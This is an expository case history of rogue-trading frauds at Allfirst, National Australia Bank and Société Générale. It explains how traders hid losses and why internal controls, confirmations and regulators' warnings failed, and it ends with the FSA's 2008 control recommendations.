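### Allfirst: three offices under one boss

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) of Dublin owned Allfirst, a retail bank in Baltimore. In February 2002 Allfirst discovered that John Rusnak, a currency trader, had hidden losses of $691.2 million. The fullest account is *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c* (2002), by Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. It is usually called the Ludwig report, after Promontory's head, Eugene Ludwig. The investigators had only 30 days and no power to compel witnesses, and Rusnak refused to speak to them, but they interviewed about 55 current and former employees and read the bank's electronic records.

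Unlike Leeson's company, Allfirst had separate front, middle and back offices, each with its own head. But all three reported to the treasurer, David Cronin, who was also responsible for making the trading profitable. The middle and back offices had once reported to Bob Ray, who ran the front office. Allfirst moved them to Cronin after a supervisor recommended it, but when the offices disagreed, Cronin too often deferred to Ray.

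Rusnak told his managers that he made money from small price differences between currency options and *forwards*, which are private agreements to exchange currencies at a fixed rate on a later date. Most of his real trades were bets that the yen would rise. When the yen fell in around 1997, he lost heavily and began inventing options to cover the losses.

### The options that nobody confirmed

Rusnak usually invented options in pairs. Suppose he recorded selling a bank in Tokyo the right to sell yen at a rate far above the market's, for a premium of $10 million. At the same time he recorded buying an option from the same bank, also for $10 million, on the same terms except for the expiry date. The two premiums cancelled, so no cash had to move. The option he "sold" expired that day, while the one he "bought" ran for about a month.

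By evening the sold option had expired, and its liability was off the books. Allfirst still appeared to own an option worth $10 million, enough to hide $10 million of real losses. When that option was about to expire, Rusnak replaced it with another fake one.

Anyone who understood options should have found these trades absurd, because two options that expire a month apart should not cost the same, and no real bank would fail to exercise an option worth $10 million. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day of the trade, and its system did not alert supervisors when a valuable option expired without being exercised.

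A phone call to the supposed counterparties in Tokyo and Singapore would have exposed the trades, even to someone who knew nothing about options. At first Rusnak forged confirmations. From September 1998 he mostly stopped, because he had apparently persuaded the back-office employee who confirmed his trades that a pair of trades with no net cash payment needed no confirmation. The employee would also have had to make the calls in the middle of the night. The employee told investigators that senior colleagues had approved the practice at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators found no one else who would confirm this, and the practice had begun well before then.

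Allfirst's internal auditors could have found the gap. In 1999 they tested none of Rusnak's trades for confirmation. In August 2000 they tested 25 treasury transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options then on the books were false. According to the Ludwig report, testing one more option would have raised the chance of finding a false one to about 75 per cent, and testing four more would have raised it above 95 per cent.

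The losses were still fairly small at that stage, as the investigators' figures show.

| Date | Invented assets | Unrecorded debts | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1999 | $89.8 million | none | $89.8 million |
| 31 December 2000 | $300.8 million | none | $300.8 million |
| 31 December 2001 | $293.2 million | $380.8 million | $674.0 million |
| 8 February 2002 | $291.6 million | $397.3 million | $691.2 million |

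The final total includes $2.3 million of trading losses that Rusnak had recorded properly.

Rusnak's unrecorded debts came from his need for cash. Leeson had to meet margin calls every day, but Rusnak did most of his real trading through *prime brokerage accounts*, in which a large bank settles a client's trades with everyone else. His accounts settled once a month and required no collateral. But he eventually had to pay for his losses, and in 2001 his managers told him to use less of Allfirst's own money. He then sold five real options for a total of $300 million. The buyers paid almost the full value up front and could expect it back a year later, so the sales were in effect loans to Allfirst. He hid the debt by recording invented trades in which Allfirst bought the options back.

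### Prices from the trader's own computer

Allfirst's policy required its back office to value currency positions every month at prices obtained independently of the traders. A US bank regulator complained about the pricing in 1995, and internal auditors complained again in 1998. Management then corrected the monthly pricing, but the prices used for daily checks became less independent.

Treasury staff had once printed these daily rates from Reuters, a market-data service, and checked them by hand. In 2000 an analyst in the middle office proposed a spreadsheet that would collect them automatically. Rusnak said he also needed the rates, to stay within his risk limit, and offered to supply them from one of his own files. So the rates went from his Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and from there to a database that all three offices used.

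In July 2000 a risk analyst from outside the treasury learned of this and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". She asked why the back office could not get its own rates. The middle-office analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay for a $10,000 data feed.

She did not alert senior managers and tried to follow it up herself. In the spring of 2001 she and a colleague got hold of the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, took their figures from his computer instead of directly from Reuters. They lowered the rating for control of market risk from "Good" to "Weak", but the more prominent overall rating fell only to "Acceptable". The back office did not start using a separate download until October, fourteen months after she first noticed the problem, and even then the download ran on Rusnak's terminal.

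Nobody checked whether he had already used the opportunity. Internal auditors were reassured in October because his current prices matched independent ones, but that match could not show whether he had manipulated prices over the previous year. AIB's trading experts later found that he had done so to keep his reported losses within his limit, and had apparently stopped in April 2001, at about the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet.

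Rusnak also supplied figures for the main measure of his risk, *value at risk*, which estimates how much a portfolio could plausibly lose. Allfirst's model simulated 1,000 possible market outcomes and took the tenth worst, so losses should have exceeded that figure only about one time in a hundred. Rusnak's limit was $1.55 million. The middle-office employee who calculated his value at risk used a spreadsheet that took data from his computer, where he listed "holdover" trades, supposedly made too late in the day for the main system. The trades were fictitious and made his position look smaller. She could have caught him by checking whether each one appeared in the next day's records. AIB's staff later found holdovers on 52 of the 58 days they sampled.

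Enforced leave should expose a trick that needs attention nearly every working day, as Rusnak's holdovers did. If he had been completely away for two weeks, the holdovers would have stopped and his risk figure would probably have jumped. But Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was on holiday. Leave would have been less likely to expose the invented options, since each lasted about a month and might not have needed replacing while he was gone.

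### How Rusnak kept the back office quiet

Control staff at Allfirst raised problems, but their bosses usually settled them in Rusnak's favour. In June 2000 the back office asked about a missing confirmation for an earlier trade. Rusnak produced one with that day's date, and treasury managers accepted it without asking whether he had made the trade only after the back office's question. Back-office staff came to see confirmation as a pointless formality and believed that managers favoured traders because traders earned the money.

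Rusnak also frightened the back-office staff. Several witnesses described him berating them, and documents from the time record threats to have them fired. The head of the back office collected his staff's emails about this and took them to Cronin, who called a meeting and asked everyone to treat one another with respect. Ray tried to have the risk analysts send him all their questions about Rusnak instead of asking Rusnak directly.

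Rusnak once exceeded the $100 million limit on trades with UBS by $86 million. The breach was recorded as "trader error", and the middle office and the credit department each left the investigation to the other. In May 2001 AIB's chief executive heard from a market source that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. He phoned Cronin, who said that turnover averaged $159 million a day. Cronin then began to receive daily reports, which on some days showed turnover of nearly $4 billion, but he continued to let Rusnak trade.

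### How Allfirst found out

In early December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on the employee's desk. The employee explained that the trades offset each other and were with Asian banks. The supervisor pointed out that the trades expired on different dates, so they did not offset, and that every trade needed confirming anyway. He recalled ordering the employee to confirm them, but the employee recalled only a request to look into it. Neither called Asia, and the supervisor assumed the matter was closed.

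In January Cronin learned that Allfirst had traded $25 billion of currency in December, and he decided to close Rusnak's positions. This prompted the supervisor to look again on 30 January, and he found more tickets without confirmations, bringing the total to twelve. That night the employee finally phoned the Asian banks. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade options of that kind.

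By Friday morning Rusnak had delivered twelve written confirmations with counterfeit logos. Investigators later found them on his computer in a file named "fake docs". The back office thought the confirmations looked false and insisted on confirming by phone. Ray agreed that they looked odd, but warned that if Rusnak resigned, the loss of his profits would mean job cuts in the back office. On Monday 4 February Rusnak did not come to work. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of seven and a half years, according to The Treasurer (2004), the magazine of a British association for corporate treasurers.

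### National Australia Bank

Two years later National Australia Bank (NAB), Australia's largest bank, lost A$360 million on currency options. Four traders, Luke Duffy, David Bullen, Gianni Gray and Vince Ficarra, had bet heavily on the US dollar, which fell by about ten cents against the Australian dollar. They hid their losses by recording real trades incorrectly, entering false ones, and valuing positions at the wrong rates.

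The accounting firm PwC investigated for the bank and reported in March 2004. According to Finance Train's *Case Study*, a summary of PwC's findings, NAB's system contained false trades with a reported value of A$185 million by 12 January. The next day NAB announced a loss of A$180 million. Two weeks later, after revaluing the whole portfolio, it doubled that figure.

NAB had a separate operations division to check trades, but the traders knew when it started work. The Treasurer describes how they entered false trades or rates at about 8am to improve the previous day's result. The division began checking at 9am, so the traders had an hour to reverse the false trades and correct the rates. The staff could therefore check conscientiously and still find nothing. To catch this, they needed to check the same trades that had produced the profit figure.

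In October 2003 junior back-office staff stopped checking internal option trades, those between two desks of the same bank, which gave the traders an easier method. According to *Learning lessons from NAB*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, the staff had taken a trader's email to mean that they no longer needed to check these trades, and their managers did not know.

An internal trade cannot make a bank richer. If one desk sells another an option for A$1 million more than it is worth, the first desk gains what the second loses. But if the traders enter only the first desk's side, the bank appears to have earned A$1 million. No outside bank can confirm the trade, so the only protection is to match the two sides, which the juniors had stopped doing. The traders had been smoothing their results since September 2001, but the false trades escalated after the checks ended, according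 to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*.

NAB also repeated Allfirst's mistake with prices. Its traders could alter the models that the middle office used to value currency options, and they made some options look more valuable than they were. Supervisors might have caught this by comparing the desk's profits with the general ledger, but NAB made that comparison only once a month. The front and back offices also used different systems, and the results differed so much that managers could learn little from a large daily swing in profit.

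### The warnings at NAB

Managers at NAB had plenty of other evidence. Skeers (2004), in *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses*, cited PwC's findings of about 800 breaches of trading limits, concerns from the rival bank ANZ in March 2002, and a report of odd trades in October 2003 that somebody explained away. Skeers wrote for the World Socialist Web Site, which is critical of corporate speculation, but the trade press described similar warnings. *The Treasurer* also reported that the head of foreign exchange repeatedly approved breaches of the desk's value-at-risk limit, and that the board's audit committee had received a critical report from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's banking regulator. NAB had five risk committees at the time, two of them at board level.

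APRA's own investigation found that controls had failed "at every level", according to *NAB releases Apra report*. Line managers had ignored signals from the bank's market-risk system, and the front office dismissed risk management because it believed that "profit is king". APRA also found gaps in the back office's checks. The bank had no formal policy for handling limit breaches, so when a trader broke a limit, someone signed off on it and the trader carried on.

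Catherine Walter, a NAB director, had disputed how the bank could represent PwC's report to the market and to regulators, in letters that she later gave to a parliamentary committee (Walter, 2004). APRA, the regulator, separately reached many of the same conclusions as PwC, so the main findings do not depend on an investigator the bank had hired.

Junior employees raised the alarm in January 2004. NAB dismissed the four traders and their direct supervisor, and three more senior managers left. APRA kept the currency options desk closed until the bank met its requirements, which included a formal policy on risk limits by 30 April, as *Report damns NAB’s internal controls while regulator demands changes* explains. *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed* (Tyson-Chan, 2006) reports that APRA did not approve the last of the fixes until December 2006.

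### Were the duties really separate?

Arguably, neither bank had truly separated its duties. The Ludwig report lists a lack of segregation among Allfirst's failings. One man there was responsible for both profits and controls, and Rusnak supplied the figures that others used to check him. NAB's traders could alter the middle office's models. On this view, both banks simply fell short of the separate reporting lines and independent prices that the Basel Committee had recommended in 1994.

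That explains the false prices well, but not the missing confirmations. The employee at Allfirst was responsible for confirming trades, was not a trader himself, and could have phoned Tokyo without Rusnak's help. At NAB, the juniors had their own managers, who could have told them to ignore the email.

The order of events at Allfirst suggests that confirming trades mattered more than getting independent prices. The back office got its own price download in October 2001, but the fraud continued for almost four more months. Once the employee phoned the Asian banks, the fraud was over in five days. A separate office gave no protection while it skipped confirmation calls, deferred to the trader, or took its figures from him.

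Banks therefore need a way to notice when a check has stopped. The Ludwig report recommended that Allfirst keep a list of unconfirmed trades, showing how long each had been outstanding, for an independent group to review. It also recommended that the bank confirm every open trade with every counterparty on one date each year. Either measure would probably have exposed Rusnak long before 2002, if staff had included the Asian options. At NAB, a daily count of matched internal trades would have dropped to zero in October 2003, and even a manager who did not understand options could have asked why.

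The investigators also wanted the back office and risk control to report to the chief executive through the finance chief or another senior executive outside the trading business. This would have made it harder for Ray to threaten back-office jobs. The investigators recommended experienced, well-trained staff too, because a new reporting line would not have helped anyone recognise a nonsensical option. They found no firm evidence that anyone else in Allfirst's treasury knew about the fraud. Rusnak did not need an accomplice, because the people who should have checked his trades believed him.

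## Société Générale, 2005 to 2008: separate controls that did not stop the trader

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid bets that cost it €4.9 billion. He never ran the back office, and the staff who recorded, settled and checked his trades worked in other departments under other managers. The operations division housed the middle and back offices, the finance division compared their figures with the accounts, and the risk department reported to the top of the group. Formally, the bank had separated trading from the back office, as Barings' auditors had asked that bank to do in 1994. Société Générale's control staff queried Kerviel's trades more than seventy times, but he kept trading until January 2008.

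The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors dated 20 May. The bank was pursuing Kerviel through the courts at the time, so it had reason to show that nobody above him knew. The inspectors did criticise some managers sharply, and a board committee had the accounting firm PwC review their work, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). But the inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager or the assistant they suspected of helping him. The judgment of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2010), the court that tried Kerviel, adds witness statements and the banking regulator's findings.

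### What Kerviel was supposed to do

Kerviel joined the bank in August 2000 and worked in the middle office, then as a trader's assistant, before he became a trader on the Delta One Listed Products desk in January 2005. His main job was to trade *turbo warrants* with the bank's clients. A turbo warrant is an option that becomes void if a share index or other price touches a set level. Each time the bank sold one, it offset the risk with an opposite trade in futures or shares and earned a small margin. From July 2007 he also bought turbo warrants from rival banks and offset their risk too.

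The desk's traders could together carry up to €125 million of risk overnight. That limit applied only to the difference between purchases and sales, and the bank set no limit on the size of the positions themselves. So a trader with €30 billion of real sales and €30 billion of invented purchases appeared to be taking almost no risk. In October 2007, the month Kerviel's hidden position reached €30 billion, the risk department caught the desk €10 million over its limit because he had not offset his bets on three companies' shares.

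In its complaint, the bank stressed how well Kerviel knew the middle and back offices, where he had kept up good relations since becoming a trader. The traders at National Australia Bank had also known when the checks took place, but Kerviel had learned the system by working in it.

### How he hid the bets

Société Générale's inspectors counted three kinds of false entry.

| False entry | Number found | What it hid |
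|---|---|---|
| Fictitious trades, later cancelled | 947 | The size of his bets, and gains or losses on bets still open |
| Pairs of fictitious trades at false prices | 115 | Gains or losses on bets he had closed |
| Temporary provisions | At least 9 | Either kind of gain or loss, for part of a month |

The 947 fictitious trades ran in the opposite direction to his real ones, so the two seemed to cancel out. In one of the pairs, by contrast, on 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in Solarworld, a German solar company, at €63 each and selling the same number at €53. This left him with no shares and a paper loss of €22.7 million, which offset a real gain he wanted to hide.

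A provision was an adjustment that corrected errors in the computer's valuation of a position. Most were no larger than a few hundred thousand euros. Kerviel's largest, on 10 January 2008, hid almost €1.5 billion of profit. Staff reviewed provisions only at the end of the month, and he generally cancelled his before then.

The bank intended only trading assistants to enter provisions, but its software let traders enter them too, so Kerviel could do it from his own account. In its first complaint to prosecutors, the bank alleged that he had misused a middle-office employee's access. The inspectors later concluded that the bank's investigators had misread the evidence, and they found no sign that he had used anyone's login without that person's knowledge.

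### Why cancelling defeated the check

A trade counted in Kerviel's risk and profit figures as soon as he entered it into the front-office system, but the back office confirmed it only later. He chose trades with a long gap between entry and confirmation.

Many of his fictitious trades had a start date more than a month away, and banks customarily confirm such trades only a few days before they start. Suppose he recorded a purchase on 1 March with a start date of 10 April. The back office would ask the other party to confirm it around 5 April, and until then the purchase would offset a real sale in the risk figures. On 4 April he could cancel it and enter another starting in May, so the back office would have nothing to confirm the next day.

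He also recorded trades with Click Options, a wholly owned subsidiary of Société Générale. The bank did not confirm trades inside the group, and compared its books with the subsidiary's only once a month. For other trades he left the counterparty's name blank or entered a placeholder such as "pending". Placeholders had a legitimate use, for instance when a new client was not yet in the database. A trade under a placeholder counted in the risk figures but did not pass into the back office's systems. When middle-office staff eventually asked who the other party was, he had already cancelled the trade or cancelled it then. Of the 947 fictitious trades, 620 were futures with a blank or "pending" counterparty, though the inspectors accept that a few of the blanks may have been honest errors.

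Rusnak's false options at Allfirst went undetected because nobody confirmed them. At Société Générale, staff could confirm every trade on their list and still miss the fraud, because Kerviel removed his trades from the list first. To catch him, they had to look for removed trades, but the bank had no controls on cancelled or modified trades. It also had none on trades with delayed start dates, trades under placeholder names, very large positions, or provisions during the month. The inspectors thought such checks would probably have exposed him.

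The bank already had the records it needed to check cancelled trades. The inspectors identified the fictitious trades largely by reviewing those the trader had cancelled. They then searched the bank's equity, interest-rate, currency and commodity trading worldwide for the same patterns, examined 315 employees whose activity stood out, and found no one else using his methods. If the bank could search all those businesses within four months, it could have monitored one trader's cancellations as they happened.

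When staff wanted evidence for one of his explanations, Kerviel forged it. Between May 2007 and January 2008, he forwarded colleagues seven fake emails that appeared to come from people at Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas, JP Morgan and others. The inspectors found no such messages from those senders in the bank's email archive. According to the judgment, in spring 2007 he also used a Finnish-language description of some warrants. Its figures matched his story, and the staff did not have time to verify the rest.

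### From €10 million to €49 billion

| Date | Hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz |
| August 2006 | About €140 million in shares |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion, betting that German shares would fall |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion, betting on a fall |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, betting on a fall |
| 31 December 2007 | None in index futures |
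| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise |

At the end of July 2007, Kerviel had an unrealised loss of about €2.2 billion on his bets. The American mortgage crisis then pushed share prices down, and by the end of the year he had made €1.5 billion.

That left him with a profit too large to explain, so he hid it. He declared €43 million from trading for the year. After he was caught, he told managers he had wanted to keep some gains back to meet future targets. In January he reversed direction and built the €49 billion position in less than three weeks.

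The bank discovered the position on 20 January 2008 and sold it over the next three days as markets fell, losing €6.4 billion. After subtracting the €1.5 billion gain from 2007, the net loss was €4.9 billion. According to the judgment, the position was down about €2.7 billion when the selling began, so more than half of the €6.4 billion loss arose while the bank was closing the position.

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had taken money from the bank, and police found nothing suspicious in his accounts. But he stood to gain through his bonus. He received €60,000 for 2006, and for 2007 he asked for €600,000 and got €300,000.

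### Seventy-five warnings

The inspectors' interim report of February 2008 lists 75 warnings about Kerviel's trades, from June 2006 to January 2008. By May the inspectors had revised the list to 74. They tied 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other ten to it. One of the warnings, in January 2008, led the bank to discover the fraud.

Some of the warnings look obvious in hindsight. In May 2007 operations staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June the accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of Click Options. In July, six months before the bank caught Kerviel, an employee in effect described his method, noticing that he had entered a trade just before the system saved its figures and then cancelled it before the back office received it, which left a €250 million discrepancy.

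In December Kerviel himself asked the operations division why his results showed €1.2 million in brokerage commissions. The staff found the amount surprising, checked that it matched the invoices, and told no one.

Société Générale's inspectors found that control staff mostly followed their procedures, with only three significant breaches. But staff "did not systematically check in further detail", and they rarely told a supervisor about an anomaly, even one involving hundreds of millions of euros, unless the procedure required it. Risk staff attributed their 25 alerts to recurring problems in recording trades. The accountants asked operations about the Click Options differences, as they were supposed to, and accepted the explanation that Kerviel had entered the wrong counterparty.

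The procedures made this likely. Back-office employees had to clear discrepancies, and when Kerviel cancelled the trade behind one, it went away, so staff treated the cancellation as the solution when it should have aroused suspicion. He also varied his methods so that he seldom dealt with the same people twice. The warnings came from eleven kinds of check, and no one was responsible for putting them together. A monthly count of queries per trader, sent to somebody outside the trading business, might have been more useful than another check.

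The Commission bancaire, then France's banking regulator, judged the controls more harshly than the bank did. It reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million, less than a thousandth of the loss. According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the regulator found serious failures of supervision by managers, too few control staff, too little awareness of fraud, and delays in acting on earlier recommendations. Although Société Générale had separate control departments, the regulator also found that it had not kept the units that made trades strictly independent of those that validated and settled them.

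The French economy minister had reported to the prime minister even sooner, on 4 February 2008, eleven days after the bank announced the fraud. Société Générale drew on the report for a repair plan that included biometric logins, better procedures for alerts, and closer attention to fraud across departments. Biometric logins would have done little to stop Kerviel, since he used his own account. Clearer rules on who should be told about a discrepancy would have addressed the problem more directly.

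### A desk without a manager

Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. For two and a half months nobody supervised the desk day to day. The desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading book. He built his first multibillion-euro position in this period.

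The new manager had come from another kind of work and had no specific knowledge of trading. Each day he properly checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, but the fictitious trades had already distorted that figure. He did not use the database of individual trades or the tool that explained where profits came from. The inspectors believed either would have led him to the fraud. His own boss knew he lacked experience but gave him little help.

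Kerviel's results should also have prompted questions. His declared earnings grew sixfold in 2007 and made up 59 per cent of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million to trading rivals' turbo warrants, but inspectors who rebuilt those trades one by one could account for only about €3 million. The head of the equity derivatives business told investigators that the results were consistent with Kerviel's activity, and pointed out that 15 traders had earned more. Their higher earnings may explain why Kerviel did not stand out on the trading floor, but not how he could earn so much in a job that was supposed to carry little risk.

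Kerviel took four days off in 2007. Enforced leave might have exposed him, because he needed a steady supply of new trades to replace the cancelled ones. The head of Delta One four times formally raised his reluctance to take holidays. Kerviel spoke of his father's death, and the manager accepted this.

### The cash and the exchange

Unlike Leeson, who had to ask London for cash, Kerviel did not have to ask anyone. Société Générale's back office made one payment a day to each clearing house for all its traders' futures, so the payments did not show his margin calls separately. The bank's inspectors compared the payments with his positions and found no clear connection for the period before mid-January 2008.

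His deposits were easier to see. Fimat, a brokerage owned by the bank, cleared the bank's futures trades in Germany and sent a daily statement of the deposits required for each account. One account served only Kerviel's main trading book. From April 2007 it accounted for an average of a quarter of the net deposits, and in early November it reached 60 per cent. But the team that received the statement was responsible only for supplying enough securities to cover the total. It never analysed the individual accounts and did not know that this one was his.

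In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to add more than €500 million in cash to the deposits five times, compared with once in all of 2007. No procedure set an amount at which someone should ask why. A monthly breakdown of the costs went to an executive five levels above Kerviel, who was too senior to study it line by line. Kerviel's immediate managers did not receive it.

Eurex, the German futures exchange, became suspicious of Kerviel's trades and wrote to the bank's compliance department on 7 November 2007 to ask about the strategy behind them. A compliance officer passed the letter to Kerviel, who supplied two drafts of an answer. Eurex was not satisfied and wrote again on 26 November. It mentioned purchases of more than 6,000 contracts on the DAX, the German share index, within two hours, which the inspectors valued at nearly €1.2 billion. The bank's second answer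 also relied on what Kerviel had said.

Barings had made the same mistake with the Singapore exchange's letter in January 1995. In Société Générale's defence, Eurex did not ask about the size of Kerviel's trading as such, had the direction of his positions wrong, and did not take up the bank's offer of a conference call. But the second letter went to Kerviel's manager, who could have asked why a trader of turbo warrants needed €1.2 billion of futures in an afternoon. Eurex was preparing a third letter when the fraud came out.

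Fimat had doubts too, and in November 2007 it investigated a sharp rise in one desk's revenue, much of which came from Kerviel's orders. The investigators suggested discussing the volumes with Société Générale, but Fimat's managers thought it was too early.

### The copy he could not change

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his €1.5 billion profit behind eight fictitious forwards with Click Options, a subsidiary of the bank. In early January he changed the counterparty to Baader, a small German broker, to avoid the monthly comparison of books with the subsidiary. Baader had no agreement with the bank to put up collateral, so the bank's systems treated the trades as a huge unsecured exposure.

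The risk department noticed on 7 January 2008. The employee who followed up asked Kerviel for an explanation and later admitted she had not understood it. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

This time a copy of the trades survived, because on 8 January the back office had sent its trade file to the finance division, which used it to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold. Kerviel could cancel the trades in the live system, but not in that file. On 15 January the calculation produced an enormous figure for Baader. According to the judgment, the eight trades had a face value of €80 billion and required €2.4 billion in capital.

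Kerviel said he had cancelled the trades. This answer had worked before, but the finance staff were preparing year-end figures and had to know whether the trades had existed on 31 December. They kept asking for three days. At a meeting on 17 January, he learned that the missing collateral agreement was causing the problem and said the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, a change that would have reduced the figure to about €390 million.

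On 18 January a manager in the trading division thought it odd that a broker was party to such large trades. He could not follow Kerviel's explanation by email, so he went to Kerviel's desk. Kerviel sent him two forged confirmations that day. On Saturday 19 January the head of Delta One spoke to the Deutsche Bank trader named on one of them, who said he had made none of the trades. As at Allfirst, the fraud ended once someone contacted the supposed counterparty directly.

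### The assistant in the middle office

The bank's interim report found no evidence that anyone had helped Kerviel. By May 2008 the inspectors had changed their minds about one person, the middle-office assistant who worked with him. Almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades had been entered under the assistant's name, along with seven provisions of more than €50 million each. On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent Kerviel an email with €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, very close to the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated. When colleagues asked the assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged.

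Société Générale called these signs of possible collusion and left it to the courts to confirm them, but the courts did not. Investigating judges placed the assistant under formal investigation in August 2008 for complicity in entering false data. He denied knowingly taking part, and the judges later dropped the case against him without a trial, as the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris records.

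The job of Kerviel's assistant was a weak point in the controls. Middle-office assistants entered trades at a trader's request and also did the first checks on that trader's positions and profits, so the bank had not separated recording from checking. Because the assistant belonged to the operations division, other departments could mistake an explanation he passed on from Kerviel for an independent one, even if he was honest and trusted Kerviel.

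### Did his superiors know?

Kerviel has long maintained that his superiors must have known. He told police he could not believe they were unaware of the amounts, and listed the signs they had seen: the discrepancies, the Eurex letters, his unused holidays, and results too large for the trades he declared. At his trial he said he had made money in full view of everyone, but he also admitted he had gone too far.

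The bank accepts part of this. Its inspectors found that managers had tolerated bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, and that he had discussed them with his former manager by email. Other traders on the desk knew about them too. But colleagues' estimates of the size of his positions were all far below €30 billion. Those given to investigators were in the tens of millions of euros, or at most about €200 million. The assistant told the judges that Kerviel's declared results could only have come from positions of hundreds of millions, perhaps as much as a billion.

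The inspectors concluded that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his colleagues knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. Kerviel supported the bank on this when he told the police that his superiors would have made him cut his positions if they had appeared without the false cover. The head of Delta One said he would have closed the position and dismissed Kerviel at once if the €2 billion loss in the summer of 2007 had come to light.

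Kerviel's false trades distorted the reports that his bosses read, and he gave them untrue answers when they asked questions. If they had privately approved, he would have needed to deceive only the control departments. The evidence fits managers who knew that he gambled, liked the results and did not ask how much he was staking. That would make them negligent rather than complicit, and the French courts eventually treated the bank in much the same way.

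### The courts

The Paris court convicted Kerviel on 5 October 2010 of breach of trust, fraudulently entering data in a computer system, forgery and using forged documents. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and banned him permanently from working in financial markets. It also ordered him to pay the bank €4,915,610,154, its entire net loss, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) records. The appeal court also found him guilty and ordered him to pay €4.9 billion.

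In March 2014 the Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for criminal and civil cases, upheld the conviction and prison sentence but cancelled the damages, because the appeal court had ignored the bank's own faults. Until then, French criminal courts had refused to reduce compensation for victims of deliberate property offences, even when the victim's carelessness had contributed to the loss. Le Club des juristes (2016), a French legal think tank, ranks the change among the most remarkable reversals in criminal case law in decades.

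On 23 September 2016, a court in Versailles held Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss and cut the damages he owed from about €4.9 billion to €1 million. Dufour (2016), in *Affaire Kerviel*, thought the result suited the case but raised questions of legal principle. Ouriemmi and Gérard (2017), in *La responsabilisation de la Société Générale*, describe Kerviel as solely guilty under criminal law and the bank as accountable under civil law.

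Kerviel also fought his dismissal. In June 2016 a labour tribunal found that the bank had dismissed him without a genuine and serious reason. Its award included €100,000 for the dismissal and €20,000 for how it was done, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2018). That court ruled against him on appeal in December 2018. In its 2019–20 session the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, heard him in an inquiry into the independence of the judiciary, but the chairman told him the inquiry would not retry his case.

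When the case over Kerviel's dismissal reached the Cour de cassation (2021), the two sides still disputed what the bank had known. The appeal judges had relied on his criminal conviction, but Kerviel argued that it could not settle whether the bank had known, because a person can commit breach of trust even if the victim is aware of it. The reduction in damages does not depend on whether the bank knew, since a bank that knew nothing could still have been careless.

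## New rules from 2008 to 2010, and the UBS loss of 2011

In early 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks, expected them to separate the duties of traders, risk managers and back-office staff, The Independent reported. Société Générale had formally separated these duties and still lost €4.9 billion. A regulator who checked only whether a bank's departments were separate would therefore have learned little about its risk of a similar loss.

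Over the next three years, supervisors in London and across the European Union paid more attention to whether the checks worked. They asked whether the staff who found a discrepancy understood it and could reject a trader's explanation. The Basel Committee had asked for competent and independent control staff in the 1990s, but the new guidance was much more specific about what those staff should do each day. UBS, a large Swiss bank, reviewed its defences in July 2008 in light of the British guidance. Three years later, a trader in its London branch lost $2.3 billion.

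### Market Watch 25

After Société Générale announced its loss on 24 January 2008, FSA supervisors spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. On 11 March the FSA published its suggestions in issue 25 of *Market Watch*, its newsletter on market conduct. There were 17 questions and recommendations, according to *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident*. The newsletter was not binding, but the supervisors said they would keep raising these matters with banks over the following months.

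The list included segregation of duties, but many of the other items concerned how well the checks worked. For instance, banks were to have the necessary reconciliations and make sure these "operate effectively", according to Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*. They were also to analyse large first-day profits or losses on trades, and cancelled or amended trades that had a large effect on profit.

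Kerviel had hidden his positions mainly with trades that he later cancelled. The FSA wanted banks to consider whether senior trading managers and control staff would find out if a trader cancelled or amended an unusually large number of trades. It also suggested combining several "yellow" flags about one trader from different departments into a "red" one, according to a compliance blogger's summary, *Rogue Trader Risk* (2008). Société Générale had received more than seventy warnings about Kerviel, but nobody there was responsible for reviewing them together.

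According to Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks*, other suggestions were that banks should let staff use only the computer functions their duties require, and should consider specific steps when someone moves from the back or middle office to trading. The blogger's summary also mentions checking whether a trader is logging in from a back-office computer.

### The two-week break

The FSA also said that traders should be "encouraged or required" to take two continuous weeks of holiday. This was a recommendation, as eFinancialCareers' *Caribbean courtesy of Kerviel?* (2008) correctly said, though Personnel Today's *Forced holidays could be key to beating the rogue traders* presented it as a call for compulsory leave. The recommendation was weaker than the Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance.

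The British regulator also suggested a *desk holiday*, in which a trader stops valuing his own positions for a while and a colleague takes over. This costs the bank less than giving him two weeks of leave, and can work in countries where employers cannot legally force staff to take leave. However, the trader may still be in the building and able to explain any oddity the colleague finds. A desk holiday therefore works best if the bank also cuts off his access to the trading systems and the colleague takes questions to someone else.

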